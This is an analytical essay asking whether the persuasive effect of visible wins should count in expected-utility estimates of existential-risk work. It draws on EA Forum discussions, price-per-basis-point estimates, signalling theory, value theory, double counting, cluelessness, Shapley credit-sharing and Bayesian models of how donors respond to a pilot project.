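# Should the signalling value of a visible win count in the expected utility of existential-risk work?

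## Existential-risk work and its shortage of visible wins

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The most often cited sources are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and powerful artificial intelligence, while asteroids are cited less often. A fairly small number of researchers, charities and policy specialists try to reduce the risk. Many of them belong to, or work closely with, effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and labour do the most good.

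Suppose a team persuades the companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The safeguard makes an engineered pandemic slightly less likely. It is also a success that outsiders can see, so a donor who had dismissed the field as speculation may now give to it, and a biologist may change jobs to join it. Should an estimate of the project's value include this second effect? No paper appears to address the question explicitly, so the arguments have to come from decision theory, the economics of charitable giving and internet forums, where people in the field discuss much of their thinking publicly.

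### What goes into the estimate

The usual tool is expected utility. An evaluator lists the possible outcomes, gives each a utility (a number for how good it is), multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. Take a century with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, and let survival count for 100 and catastrophe for 0. If the safeguard brings the chance down to 9.99%, the sum changes like this:

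Without the safeguard: 0.9000 × 100 + 0.1000 × 0 = 90.00

With the safeguard: 0.9001 × 100 + 0.0999 × 0 = 90.01

These numbers are invented, but the size of the change is realistic for the field, where researchers measure reductions in existential risk in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by one basis point averts 800,000 deaths in expectation, not counting the people who would have lived later.

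The comparison works only if the first line describes the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the team. If the DNA companies would have started screening two years later anyway, the team can claim only two years of protection. Funders also want to know the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar or worker would add. That can be well below the average if earlier money has already paid for the best projects.

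If the donor who was won over then pays for another project, which removes a further tenth of a basis point of risk, the second line rises to 90.011. Whether the extra 0.001 belongs in the estimate for the original safeguard depends partly on what kinds of value a win can have and partly on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money.

### A path of many steps

The DNA example is a favourable case because the safeguard starts working as soon as the companies adopt it. Most paths to protection are longer. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how people could eat if soot from a nuclear war blocked most of the sunlight. The options include seaweed, protein made from natural gas, and crops that tolerate cold. Researchers have to find a method that works and publish it, and then a government or food company has to take it up, perhaps by writing it into an emergency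 plan. The work protects people only in a crisis that may never come, and only if officials remember the plan and carry it out in time. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, finds ALLFED hard to model because someone has to hear the advice and then someone else has to act on it.

Visible wins in existential-risk work, such as a paper or an emergency plan, are nearly always intermediate steps towards lower risk, because nobody can see the fall in risk itself. To estimate a win's value, an evaluator has to guess the odds of every later step. NunoSempere suggests doing this openly, by estimating the chance of success at each step and the size of the benefit if the project succeeds. This means "leaving the confines of scientific practice" for subjective probability. Other people need not accept the numbers, and the estimator may stop believing them too.

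No one can check the last step because an existential catastrophe happens at most once, whereas malaria kills often enough that researchers can compare villages with and without bed nets. In the example, the probability of the century ending safely is 0.9001 with the safeguard and 0.9000 without it. Survival is therefore only about 1.0001 times as likely if the safeguard works, which makes it practically no evidence that it does. If the century ends badly, there may be no one left to make the comparison.

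A randomised trial would need several copies of the world. NunoSempere calls Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors, "even more impossible" because they would need more copies. Researchers can therefore study only intermediate results. They could in principle test whether lobbying gets protective laws passed, but most interventions of this sort offer too few cases to learn from. Fellowships are more promising because researchers could compare the later careers of applicants who just made the cut with those of applicants who just missed it.

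Asteroid defence comes closest to offering a visible win. Astronomers can count asteroids, and an asteroid does not change its behaviour to get round a defence, as a bioterrorist might. But the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point. Eliminating that risk would be easy to show but would reduce total existential risk very little.

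### Two requests for examples

On 11 February 2023, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked for the best examples of work that had concretely and legibly reduced existential risk. "Legible" here means that people outside a project can see and check what it achieved. The work had to be done or inspired by longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Getting more people to think about existential risk did not qualify. The user had in mind a sceptical friend who needed convincing, and later gave three reasons for wanting the list: to stay motivated, to judge how tractable the problem is, and to make the case to others. All three concern what people believe and do after hearing of a success, rather than the reduction in risk itself.

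The answers were mixed. One respondent suggested resilient foods, ALLFED's subject, and cited a survey and a poll as evidence that the work had already lowered the risk, though a survey can record beliefs about a risk without measuring the risk itself. Another pointed to *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and to the British government's National AI Strategy, which ends with a section on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Someone else mentioned a United Nations report of September 2021 that borrowed longtermist language. On AI, the most concrete suggestion was that most of the leading companies now had safety and governance teams, though the respondent was unsure how much credit longtermists deserved.

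The asker remained unconvinced, because it was hard to tell whether any of the AI work had reduced the risk without a better understanding of how an AI catastrophe would happen. Others were unsure whether the work had reduced the risk or increased it. Longtermist money and ideas had helped some of the same AI companies get started, and one participant thought the movement might have brought a catastrophe a couple of years closer. Another replied that less cautious people might otherwise have founded similar companies a few years later. Nobody in the thread had a way to determine what would have happened without the movement.

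A similar request used a different standard. Its author wanted projects that a layperson could recognise as significant within ten seconds, and said that global health had plenty. The request probably dates from 2022 or later, since a reply mentions OpenAI's InstructGPT model. Animal welfare has some such projects too. The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from 10% in 2012 to 46% in 2025. For existential risk, the author could list a larger field, clearer concepts and more money, but these all felt like preparation for the real work. The author added that years of work whose value is hard for outsiders to see might still be the best course.

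One engineer described training neural networks to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, on a US Air Force contract, before ever hearing of effective altruism. Another respondent named reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output, which safety researchers had brought into use sooner than would otherwise have happened. The author accepted most of the arguments about AI risk but still felt unable to say how much this mattered. A success that a sympathetic reader cannot judge is unlikely to sway a sceptical donor. A further participant said that the achievements outsiders could recognise had no clear connection to existential risk, and that the field had not secured a major treaty or a national ban on dangerous virus research.

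In the 2023 thread, one critic said that the shortage of visible wins counted against the field, and worried about moving effort from measurable problems such as global health to ones that nobody can reliably affect. A defender answered that young movements begin by raising awareness, and that most longtermists had not yet reached senior enough positions to change policy. The critic replied that longtermism had been part of effective altruism almost from the start, and that many of the movement's leaders held the view. The critic added that people who justify their work by putting existential risk at, say, 17% this century ought to worry if they cannot show that they have lowered the figure. The defender said that no one could ever measure such a reduction, and preferred to rest the case on the weaker claims that the risk is not negligible and that people can meaningfully reduce it.

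Both had a point, because two kinds of evidence are missing. We can infer almost nothing from the lack of proof that the risk has fallen, since even a very successful field would lack it. The absence of treaties, bans and working defences is more informative, because a successful field would probably produce some of these in time, and outsiders could see them. The field's youth was a fair explanation for their absence in 2023, but it becomes a weaker one each year.

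A later list of the movement's achievements included helping to set up the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce and organise SecureDNA, a consortium that helps DNA-synthesis companies avoid selling materials for a bioweapon. One reader classed eight of the eleven AI entries as gains in the movement's power that showed little about whether AI had become safer. An earlier forum thread, *What are the EA movement's most notable accomplishments?*, from August 2021, had the same tilt. One participant nominated 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good. Another pointed out that the movement's share of AI-safety work looks large or small depending on how broadly one defines the term.

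Correct forecasts also earn credit. A participant in *the ai people have been right a lot* who once dismissed AI now grants that the safety community was right about how fast it would progress, but calls whether that community has changed the risk "a different debate". A correct forecast may well impress donors and recruits, then, even if the risk has not fallen. Stronger candidates for visible wins against existential risk may have emerged in 2025 and 2026. To qualify, they would need both recognition from outsiders and a credible argument that the danger is now smaller.

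### The price of a basis point

Funders still have to choose between projects, and some compare them by dividing each project's cost by the basis points of existential risk it should remove. In November 2021 the forum writer Linch asked how much the movement should be willing to pay per basis point, and offered a range of about $100 million to $1 billion. Linch was comfortable with funding work at the lower price but leaned against it at the upper one, where more research seemed a better use of money. NunoSempere describes the range as a gut feeling about the available grants. In September 2022 Linch added a note calling the numbers off-the-cuff, saying that there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them, and warning against large decisions that relied on them. People used the numbers anyway; according to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa works backwards from Linch's figure in an unpublished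 document to put prices on other things in effective altruism.

NunoSempere's minimum is far lower, at about $5.4 million per basis point. The essay appeared in July 2026, but its author wrote it some years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator. The calculation divides all the money that might go to reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by all the risk, which the author puts at 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years. Dividing the midpoints, $9 billion by 1,850 basis points, gives a little under $5 million per basis point. Spending all the field's money to bring the risk to zero would be a good outcome, so a funder who can remove a basis point of risk at this price should do so eagerly, though the figure does not imply that any such opportunity exists.

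Other estimates run into the billions, largely because they answer different questions.

| Dollars per basis point | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| about $5.4 million | all the field's money divided by all the risk |
| about $27 million (median) | the cost of risk reduction by AI-safety researchers so far, on very rough assumptions |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch's judgement of which further grants are worth making |
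| about $3 billion | the most that humanity could plausibly spend in an all-out effort |
| $3.5 billion | the lives of people now alive, at the price of saving a life through global health charities |
| $20 billion | a value that Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave in an interview, in a comparison with global development |

NunoSempere thinks people have overvalued longtermist projects by confusing what a reduction in risk is worth with what it costs. NunoSempere's example is a pair of good headphones, which may be worth $6,000 or more to their owner in calm and productivity. Paying that much would still be foolish, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, the value of the lives at stake can help a donor choose between global health and existential risk. Once a donor with a limited budget has chosen existential risk, they need to know how cheaply the best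 remaining project can reduce that risk by a basis point.

That distinction is sound, but it doesn't make the hardest input any more certain. The AI-safety row assumes that the whole research community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, a 200-fold range. NunoSempere chose the range by asking which values seemed too small or too large to believe, and the resulting price runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. SoGive's editors suspected that the true reduction could be higher than the range allows. NunoSempere also concedes that the community's overall effect may have been harmful, for much the same reason as the doubters in the 2023 thread, but models only its possible benefits.

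Suppose the success of the team's DNA safeguard brings $10 million of new money into the field. At Linch's lower price, that money would remove a tenth of a basis point of risk, but at $5.4 million per basis point it would remove nearly two, which is more than the safeguard itself removed.

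## What a visible win is worth, and whether expected utility already counts it

Screening DNA orders does good even if nobody outside the industry knows about it, but the donor's $10 million depends on the news getting out. The direct value of the success is the reduction in risk that it brings about itself, which the example put at one basis point. Its signalling value is the good or harm that results when other people see the success, change their beliefs and act differently.

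The people who evaluate the project may also learn from it. If a funder discovers that DNA companies will accept voluntary rules, it might try the same approach with laboratory equipment makers and abandon a slower plan to lobby for a law. Learning value is the gain from making better choices like these. Some philosophers would add final value, which is the value something has for its own sake. On their view, it may be good that people achieved something difficult even if nothing further comes of it.

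### Four test cases

A real success usually brings several of these values at once, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. Some hypothetical cases separate them.

Suppose the companies start screening but tell no one, so that attackers cannot find out which suppliers to avoid. The direct value remains, as does the value of whatever the team and its funder learn. If achievement is good for its own sake, that value remains too. The signalling value disappears because no outsider's beliefs change. Deterrence also disappears, because screening can only deter attackers who know about it. Many evaluators would count deterrence as direct value, although it works by changing beliefs. It can be counted as either direct or signalling value, as long as it is counted only once.

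Now suppose the screening software never worked, but everyone believes that it does. The direct value is zero. The donor still gives the $10 million, and the project it pays for may still remove a tenth of a basis point of risk, so signalling value can be positive even when the success isn't real. It can also be negative, because officials may stop looking for a better safeguard, or the donor may pay to install the useless software elsewhere. If the truth comes out, donors may trust the field less than before. Learning value is probably negative, because the evaluator also believes the software works and will choose worse projects as a result.

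A win can also be real but lucky. Perhaps the team got its agreement because one member happened to sit next to the right executive on a flight. The screening still removes its full basis point of risk, but the evaluator learns little from it about what the team will manage next. The win's signalling value depends on whether the audience knows about the flight. A donor who doesn't know may pay for several repeat attempts, all of which fail.

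Finally, the team might announce a good result at a conference where everyone already gives the field as much as they can afford. Nobody gives more, so the signalling value is close to zero. But people who agree about existential risk may still disagree about which team deserves the money, and a win can move it from one team to another. That does good only if the money moves to a better project.

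| The win | Direct value | Signalling value | Learning value | Final value, if achievement has any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | survives | none | survives | survives |
| A sham that everyone believes | none | good or harmful | probably negative | at most the feeling of success |
| Lucky and unrepeatable | survives | depends on whether the audience knows | little | doubtful |
| Shown to the already convinced | survives | little or none | survives | survives |

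### Costly signals and plain evidence

Economists use "signal" in a narrower sense, which comes largely from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see attributes such as age and education. Spence calls the attributes that applicants cannot change indices, and those that they can change, usually at some cost, signals. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. Otherwise everyone has the same reason to acquire it, and the employer learns nothing from it.

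In Spence's numerical example, half of the applicants might be worth 1 to the employer and half worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive 0.5. Say the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive would keep only 0.5 after the cost of reaching 1.5 units, so they get no education and take the wage of 1. The more productive keep 1.25, so they get the education. The employer's belief that education indicates productivity is therefore correct, as it would be for any threshold between 1 and 2.

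Education does not make anyone more productive in this example. Without it, the employer could not tell the applicants apart and would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Both groups are worse off when education is used as a signal, because one ends up with 1 and the other with 1.25. Raising the threshold leaves the educated applicants with even less and gives the employer no new information.

A visible win differs from this sort of education because it may be useful in itself, and because it can persuade people even if it took no money or effort. Suppose a donor thinks that one team in five is competent, that competent teams secure an agreement like this 60% of the time, and that other teams do so 10% of the time. Out of 100 teams, 12 of the 20 competent ones succeed, as do 8 of the other 80. A donor who sees a success should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the team is competent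 from 20% to 60%. The success is evidence of competence, and to use it the donor needs to know how often each kind of team succeeds, but not how much money or effort the success took. If luck decided everything, both kinds would succeed equally often and the donor should stay at 20%. The donor should also stay at 20% after an announcement that any team could make whether or not its software worked.

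The cost of a signal matters once the team controls what the audience sees. For example, a team could invite outsiders to place dangerous orders and see whether its software catches them. This would cost little for a team whose software works and a lot for one that would have to rig the test, so it meets Spence's condition. Reputation can also discourage false claims. Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation for honesty, but a charity that returns to the same donors every year has a reason to report accurately even when a false claim would cost little to make.

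Audiences also differ in how much they can check for themselves. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants and who differ in how much they know. Existential-risk work has a similarly mixed audience. A biologist can examine the screening software, while a lay donor may have only the announcement and the names of those who endorse it, so the same win can be strong evidence to the biologist and a weak signal to the donor. An evaluator has to subtract any money spent on making the win visible to the donor from the value of the donor's response.

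### What "intrinsic signalling value" could mean

The phrase "intrinsic signalling value" is problematic if taken literally, though someone might use it to argue for giving visible wins extra credit. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996) separates two contrasts that philosophers often conflate. One is between final goods, which are ends, and instrumental goods, which are means. The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which depends on its relations to other things. Many philosophers say "intrinsic" when they mean what Korsgaard calls "final".

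The value of persuading donors is not final, because persuasion is a means to what the donors then pay for, and not intrinsic, because it depends on there being an audience, as the secret win shows. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) describes a chain in which A is good because of B, B because of C, and so on to Z, which is good for its own sake. Only Z adds to the value in the world. In the DNA example, the news is good because it leads to a gift, the gift because it pays for a project, and the project because it protects people. An evaluator who values the news, the gift and the project separately and adds the values together counts the benefit to those people three times.

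The encyclopedia also describes a value closer to the ordinary meaning of "signal". We may call a medical test result good because it shows that a patient is healthy, although it does nothing to make the patient healthy. A win can similarly be good news about a whole field. But the news does not itself lower the risk, so it adds nothing to expected utility unless somebody acts on it.

There is a more ambitious defence of the phrase. Korsgaard suggests that a gorgeously enamelled frying pan can be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in people's lives, and Shelly Kagan says something similar of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) attributes to both the view that some final values are not intrinsic. If they are right, a famous victory over an existential risk might be good for its own sake partly because it inspired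 so many people. Others would reply, following W. D. Ross, that the value belongs to the fact that the pan or the pen played its role, not to the object. Either way, this value would be additional to the good that the inspired people go on to do, and would need its own argument.

The phrase may only mean that every win persuades people to some degree, whatever path to lower risk it lies on. A funder could ignore this effect when comparing projects if it were always the same size, but the secret win persuades nobody and the win at the conference persuades hardly anybody. The effect probably also varies with the path. A success in asteroid defence might persuade donors that asteroids are under control without making them any more confident about pandemics.

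Achievement is a better candidate for final value than persuasion. The philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes "power and experiences of achievement", along with reputation and esteem. This wording places the value in the experience, which a team could have even if it wrongly believed it had succeeded. Someone who thinks only real achievements count has to say what kind of goodness they have. *Value Theory* (2014) describes a strict view on which a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on properties that involve nothing outside it, and the test is to imagine a universe containing only that state. A safeguard would probably fail this test, because it is an achievement only if there was a danger and people to protect from it. On a less strict view, a state's intrinsic goodness is the amount of the world's goodness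 located in it, whatever that goodness depends on, which leaves room for achievement.

Even then the amount would be small beside the 800,000 expected deaths in a basis point of extinction risk. If ten people worked on the safeguard, and each one's achievement were as valuable as a whole human life, which seems generous, the total would be ten lives. The team would probably have achieved something in another project too, so achievement makes even less difference to the choice between projects.

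### The double-counting argument

The chain from A to Z leads to a more general objection. Nobody appears to have published it in full for this question, but a reconstruction needs only two premises and a conclusion:

1. The expected utility of an action covers all of its consequences, each weighted by its probability.
2. If donors give or recruits join because of a win, their doing so is a consequence of the work that produced it.
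3. Expected utility therefore already includes these effects, and anyone who adds signalling value to it counts them twice.

The conclusion follows, and the second premise is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates double counting with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, which make up a whole worth 60. Someone who also counts each pair of goods as a part of the whole, at 30, 40 and 50, gets 180. The extra 120 comes from counting the same goods again under different descriptions.

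The first premise is true of expected utility in theory, but no one has ever calculated that quantity for a real project. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), one of the founding works of modern decision theory, the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished the grand world, in which a decision-maker considers everything that could matter, from the small worlds in which people actually decide. In one of his examples, Jones is choosing between a saloon car, a convertible and keeping his money. Jones may treat owning each car as a definite outcome, but in a larger world owning either one is a gamble, since a convertible, for instance, may be worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

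The estimate of 90.01 for the DNA safeguard covers effects only up to the point when the companies start screening. Including the donor and the further tenth of a basis point raises it to 90.011. The extra 0.001 corrects a partial estimate and can be added once, but adding it again to 90.011 would be the mistake that the argument describes. Whether to add signalling value is therefore more an accounting question than an ethical one, because it depends on what the evaluator has already included.

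A funder can still count some recruits' work twice. NunoSempere's price for AI-safety research, for example, is an average over the whole community so far. It already includes the salaries and results of people who presumably joined because an earlier success impressed them. If a funder uses that average to estimate what a new project will achieve, and then adds a bonus for the recruits the project will attract, the bonus may include some work that the average already covers.

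Savage also admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice came down to judgement and experience. An evaluator has to stop tracing consequences at some point. The philosopher G. E. Moore similarly observed in 1903, in a passage Tarsney quotes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, that people generally think they have acted rationally if they expect a balance of good within a few years, months or even days. Reminding evaluators that expected utility covers every consequence does not help them decide which ones to estimate.

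### Why include this effect and leave out others?

An evaluator who counts the donors and recruits that a visible win attracts has included only one of its many indirect effects. Officials might conclude from the same news that the problem is solved, or an attacker might learn that some suppliers still do not screen. Other effects will continue for centuries in ways that nobody can foresee. A sceptic could fairly ask why the evaluator chose the effect that makes the project look better.

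In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman raised a more general version of this worry against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument's premises. Many actions affect who will exist. If you stop a friend in the street for a chat, the delay may eventually change when someone conceives a child, so that a different person is born. That person's actions have their own effects, and so on with no obvious end. The consequences you can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" beside those you can't. Lenman concludes that we don't know what reasons consequentialism gives us, and that a theory that can't guide us is inadequate.

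The forum essay *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's paper, replies that unknown stakes, however high, do not undermine ordinary expected-value judgements. If nothing suggests that the unknown effects favour one action over another, they give no reason to change the ranking. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts this kind of reasoning for what she calls simple cluelessness. Stopping to chat might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and the two possibilities cancel out. In the harder, complex cases, we have some evidence that an action will do good in the long run, some that it will do harm, and no clear way to weigh the two.

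Greaves's distinction helps with part of the sceptic's question. The evaluator can leave out the news's effects on who is born, because good and bad surprises are equally likely as far as anyone can tell. The effect on donors is different, because there is a recognisable reason why a success might lead them to give more, and researchers can check whether it does. The effects on the attacker and the complacent officials are also recognisable, and signalling value is defined to include harm as well as good, so an evaluator who includes the donors has to consider them too.

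AI shows how hard it can be to weigh the benefits of attention against the harms. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their successes attracted "more amoral mimics" such as Mistral and Inflection AI. Safety research may have a similar effect by alerting ambitious people to how powerful the technology could become. NunoSempere considers funding only work that is hard to misuse, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), but this would not prevent the unwanted attention. A funder could also accept some chance of harm and lower their estimate of the expected value accordingly. Or the harm may already be done, in which case a little more attention to AI makes no difference. That last answer is less convincing for DNA synthesis, which gets far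 less publicity, so an attacker could still learn something new from news of a safeguard.

Some philosophers think cluelessness threatens even the simple cases. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, the problem extends well beyond signalling value, because an evaluator who cannot say whether a donor's gift will turn out well over the next few centuries cannot say whether the screening will either. This may be a reason to distrust the whole estimate, but it does not justify counting the direct value and leaving out the donor's gift.

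Tarsney cites research showing that forecasts become less accurate as they reach further ahead. Donors usually respond to a visible win within months or years, so their reactions should be easier to predict than the later steps on a long path to lower risk. But the win's signalling value depends both on whether donors give and on how the projects they fund affect existential risk, and that effect is as uncertain as the direct value of any similar project.

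*Clues for Consequentialists* also offers a statistical reply to Lenman, arguing that we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when we cannot trace the results of a particular act. To apply this to visible wins, an evaluator would study many publicised successes, searching as hard for harmful imitators and complacent officials as for new gifts. If no tendency appeared, the evaluator could leave the effect out. If the evidence pointed both ways, the evaluator should enter a range that includes harm, say from a loss of 0.05 basis points to a gain of 0.1, and a project worth funding only at the top of that range would be a poor bet.

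### Two teams and a tenth of a basis point

People who agree on the size of the effect may still disagree about who should get the credit. Call the people behind the DNA safeguard team A. Their win brings in $10 million, which team B uses to remove 0.1 basis points of risk. The reduction needed both A's win and B's work, so each team can truthfully say that the full 0.1 basis points depended on it. Adding the two claims gives 0.2 basis points, twice the actual reduction.

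The Shapley value, the method for sharing credit that NunoSempere recommends as an ideal, avoids this by imagining the teams arriving in every possible order and averaging what each one adds on arrival:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, then A | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shares now add up to 0.1. Team A also keeps the full basis point from the screening, which did not depend on B. If the donor counts as a third necessary participant, each of the three gets about 0.033. NunoSempere suggests a rough substitute: reducing estimates of impact in proportion to the number of people or steps involved.

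Sharing the credit matters when someone adds up the results of many projects. A funder who values a basis point at $100 million and pays both teams for their full claims would spend $20 million on a reduction worth $10 million. But when team A is deciding what to do, it needs to know what difference its choice will make, and half the credit may not match that difference.

Suppose the safeguard will go ahead anyway, and A has to decide whether to publicise it. The publicity would take staff time that could otherwise remove 0.07 basis points of risk. If B's staff and the donor's money would otherwise do nothing for existential risk, publicity would remove 0.1 basis points, so A should publicise it. If A counted only its Shapley share of 0.05, it would refuse, and risk would be 0.03 basis points higher.

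The answer changes if B and the donor had other ways to reduce risk. Kagan (2011), discussing a factory that dumps waste, points out that when we say the results would have been better if someone had acted differently, we assume something about the alternatives. Suppose B's staff and the donor's money would otherwise have removed 0.04 basis points of risk between them. The publicity then adds only 0.06, which is less than the 0.07 A gives up for it, so A should not pursue it. The full 0.1 was too high because A had not subtracted what B and the donor gave up, but it was not double-counted in A's decision.

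A more complete Shapley calculation that included what each team could achieve separately would give the right answer in both of these cases. But it would need the same estimates of what everyone would otherwise have done, and once A has those, it can work out the difference directly. If the money and labour would have removed 0.1 basis points anyway, the publicity adds nothing, but A would still get credit for 0.05 if it simply took a half-share of B's project.

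## How to put the value of a visible win into the calculation

The cases so far began with a success or an apparent one. But funders usually have to decide before anyone knows the result, and a failure can change donors' minds too. Suppose team A wants to run a pilot in which it tries to persuade one large DNA company to start screening orders by the end of the year. If the company agrees, existential risk falls by 0.1 basis points. If it refuses, the donors following the pilot will hear about that too.

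### The terms of the estimate

An evaluator could write the pilot's value, in basis points of risk removed, like this:

value = pD + t(1 − d)[pW + (1 − p)F − N] ÷ c − k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the probability of a win |
| D | the direct value of a win |
| W and F | what the audience will give to the field after a win (W) or a failure (F) |
| N | what the audience would give if the pilot never took place |
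| c | the price of removing a basis point with the audience's money |
| d | displacement, as a share of the good that the new money does |
| t | the share of the new money's effect that comes in time to matter |
| k | what the pilot's own money and staff would otherwise have achieved |

The formula is a reconstruction from the definition of expected utility, and no funder is known to use it in this form. The expression in square brackets is the expected change in giving, counting both success and failure. The value of d is 1 if the new money would have done equally good work elsewhere, which makes the middle term disappear, and 0 if the donor would have spent it on luxuries.

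Labour can go into the same term. If a win attracts twenty recruits and a $10 million gift that pays their salaries, the evaluator should count what the recruits achieve with the money only once.

NunoSempere advises against impact rubrics, which Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship have used outside longtermism, because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable. Adding a few fixed points for visibility, though easier for some funders, would also raise the score of every visible project, even when the middle term of the formula is zero or negative.

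### Why belief should not rise on average

Suppose the audience is a group of donors who wonder whether the field is tractable, meaning that people who work on it can actually lower the risk. They give this a probability of 0.2. They also think the pilot has a 0.5 chance of success if the field is tractable and a 0.1 chance if it isn't. Out of 1,000 fields that looked like this one, they would expect the following results:

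| | Pilot succeeds | Pilot fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field is tractable | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Field is not tractable | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The pilot therefore has a 0.18 chance of success. Of the 180 fields where it succeeds, 100 are tractable, so a win should raise the donors' belief to 100/180, or 0.556. A failure should lower it to 100/820, or 0.122. The fall is much smaller than the rise because the donors expected a failure, but it is much more likely. Weighting each belief by its probability gives 0.18 × 0.556 + 0.82 × 0.122 = 0.2, which is the donors' original belief.

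This will happen whatever numbers the donors begin with. Write T for "the field is tractable" and P(T | win) for the probability of T given a win. Multiplying P(win) by P(T | win) gives the probability that the field is tractable and the pilot succeeds. The same goes for failure, and the pilot has to do one or the other, so:

P(win) × P(T | win) + P(failure) × P(T | failure) = P(T and win) + P(T and failure) = P(T)

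A Bayesian is someone who updates their probabilities in this way. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, call it a fundamental property of Bayesian updating that people cannot expect new information to move their own beliefs in any particular direction. If the donors could already tell that they would be more confident next year, they should be more confident now.

Now suppose they give the field $100 million multiplied by their belief, which comes to $20 million today. After a win they would give $55.6 million, and after a failure $12.2 million. The expected gain is 0.18 × $35.6 million and the expected loss is 0.82 × $7.8 million. Both come to $6.4 million, so the middle term of the formula is zero.

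An evaluator who counts only the win will credit the pilot with $6.4 million that nobody should expect to arrive. Over ten similar pilots, the error would add up to $64 million. The mistake is easy to make because it's natural to think about a project's influence by asking what would happen if it worked. But donors would give the extra money only if they neither heard about the failures nor suspected any.

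### Donors with a cut-off

The gain and the loss cancel because giving is proportional to belief, but many donors don't give that way. A foundation might give a field nothing until it thinks the chance of tractability is at least 0.5, and then give $50 million. If its estimate starts at 0.2, a win raises the estimate to 0.556 and the foundation gives the $50 million. A failure changes nothing, because the foundation was already giving nothing. The chance of a win is 0.18, so the pilot raises expected donations by 0.18 × $50 million, or $9 million.

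If the foundation's belief starts at 0.6, it is already giving $50 million. Its probability of a win is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34. A win would raise its belief to 0.88 but bring in no more money. A failure would lower its belief to 0.45, and the foundation would withdraw. The chance of a failure is 0.66, so the same pilot now costs the field an expected $33 million.

The pilot raises expected donations if giving rises faster above the donor's current belief than it falls below it, even if the rise is gradual. If donors gave $100 million multiplied by the square of their belief, they would give $4 million at 0.2, about $30.9 million after a win and about $1.5 million after a failure. The pilot would then raise expected donations by about $2.8 million. If giving levelled off as donors became more confident, the pilot would lower expected donations instead.

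Many donors with different cut-offs can together behave almost like the proportional donors. Suppose a hundred people would each give $1 million, the first at a belief of 0.01, the second at 0.02 and so on up to 1. Twenty of them give today. A win would raise the number to 55 and a failure would cut it to 12, so the expected number after the pilot is still about twenty. The middle term is more likely to be large when one big funder is just short of its cut-off. An evaluator who claims a large gain from persuasion should therefore have some idea who that funder is and some evidence of what would change its mind.

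### When the evaluator knows better, or thinks so

So far the evaluator has accepted the donors' probabilities. Suppose instead that the evaluator, with good reason, puts the probability of tractability at 0.4 rather than 0.2. The probability of a win is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26. The donors' belief will still move to 0.556 after a win or 0.122 otherwise, but the evaluator thinks a win is more likely than the donors do, and so expects their belief to average about 0.235 after the pilot. If donors give in proportion to their belief, donations rise by about $3.5 million in expectation.

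Kartik and colleagues prove a general version of this. When two Bayesians start from different beliefs, each expects new information to bring the other's belief closer to their own, on average, but not past it. The result always holds when there are only two possibilities, such as tractable and not tractable, but needs further conditions when there are more. They also show that a more informative test should close more of the gap. The pilot closes about 17% of it. If a tractable field gave the pilot a 0.9 chance of success, it would close 53%, and the expected gain would be $10.6 million. A test that settled the question would be worth $20 million in expected donations, because the evaluator would expect the donors' belief to end up at 0.4 on average.

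The donors, however, expect the pilot to move the evaluator towards their view, lowering the evaluator's belief from 0.4 to 0.36 on average. Someone more sceptical than the donors, who puts the probability of tractability at only 0.1, should expect the same pilot to reduce the donors' giving by about $1.7 million.

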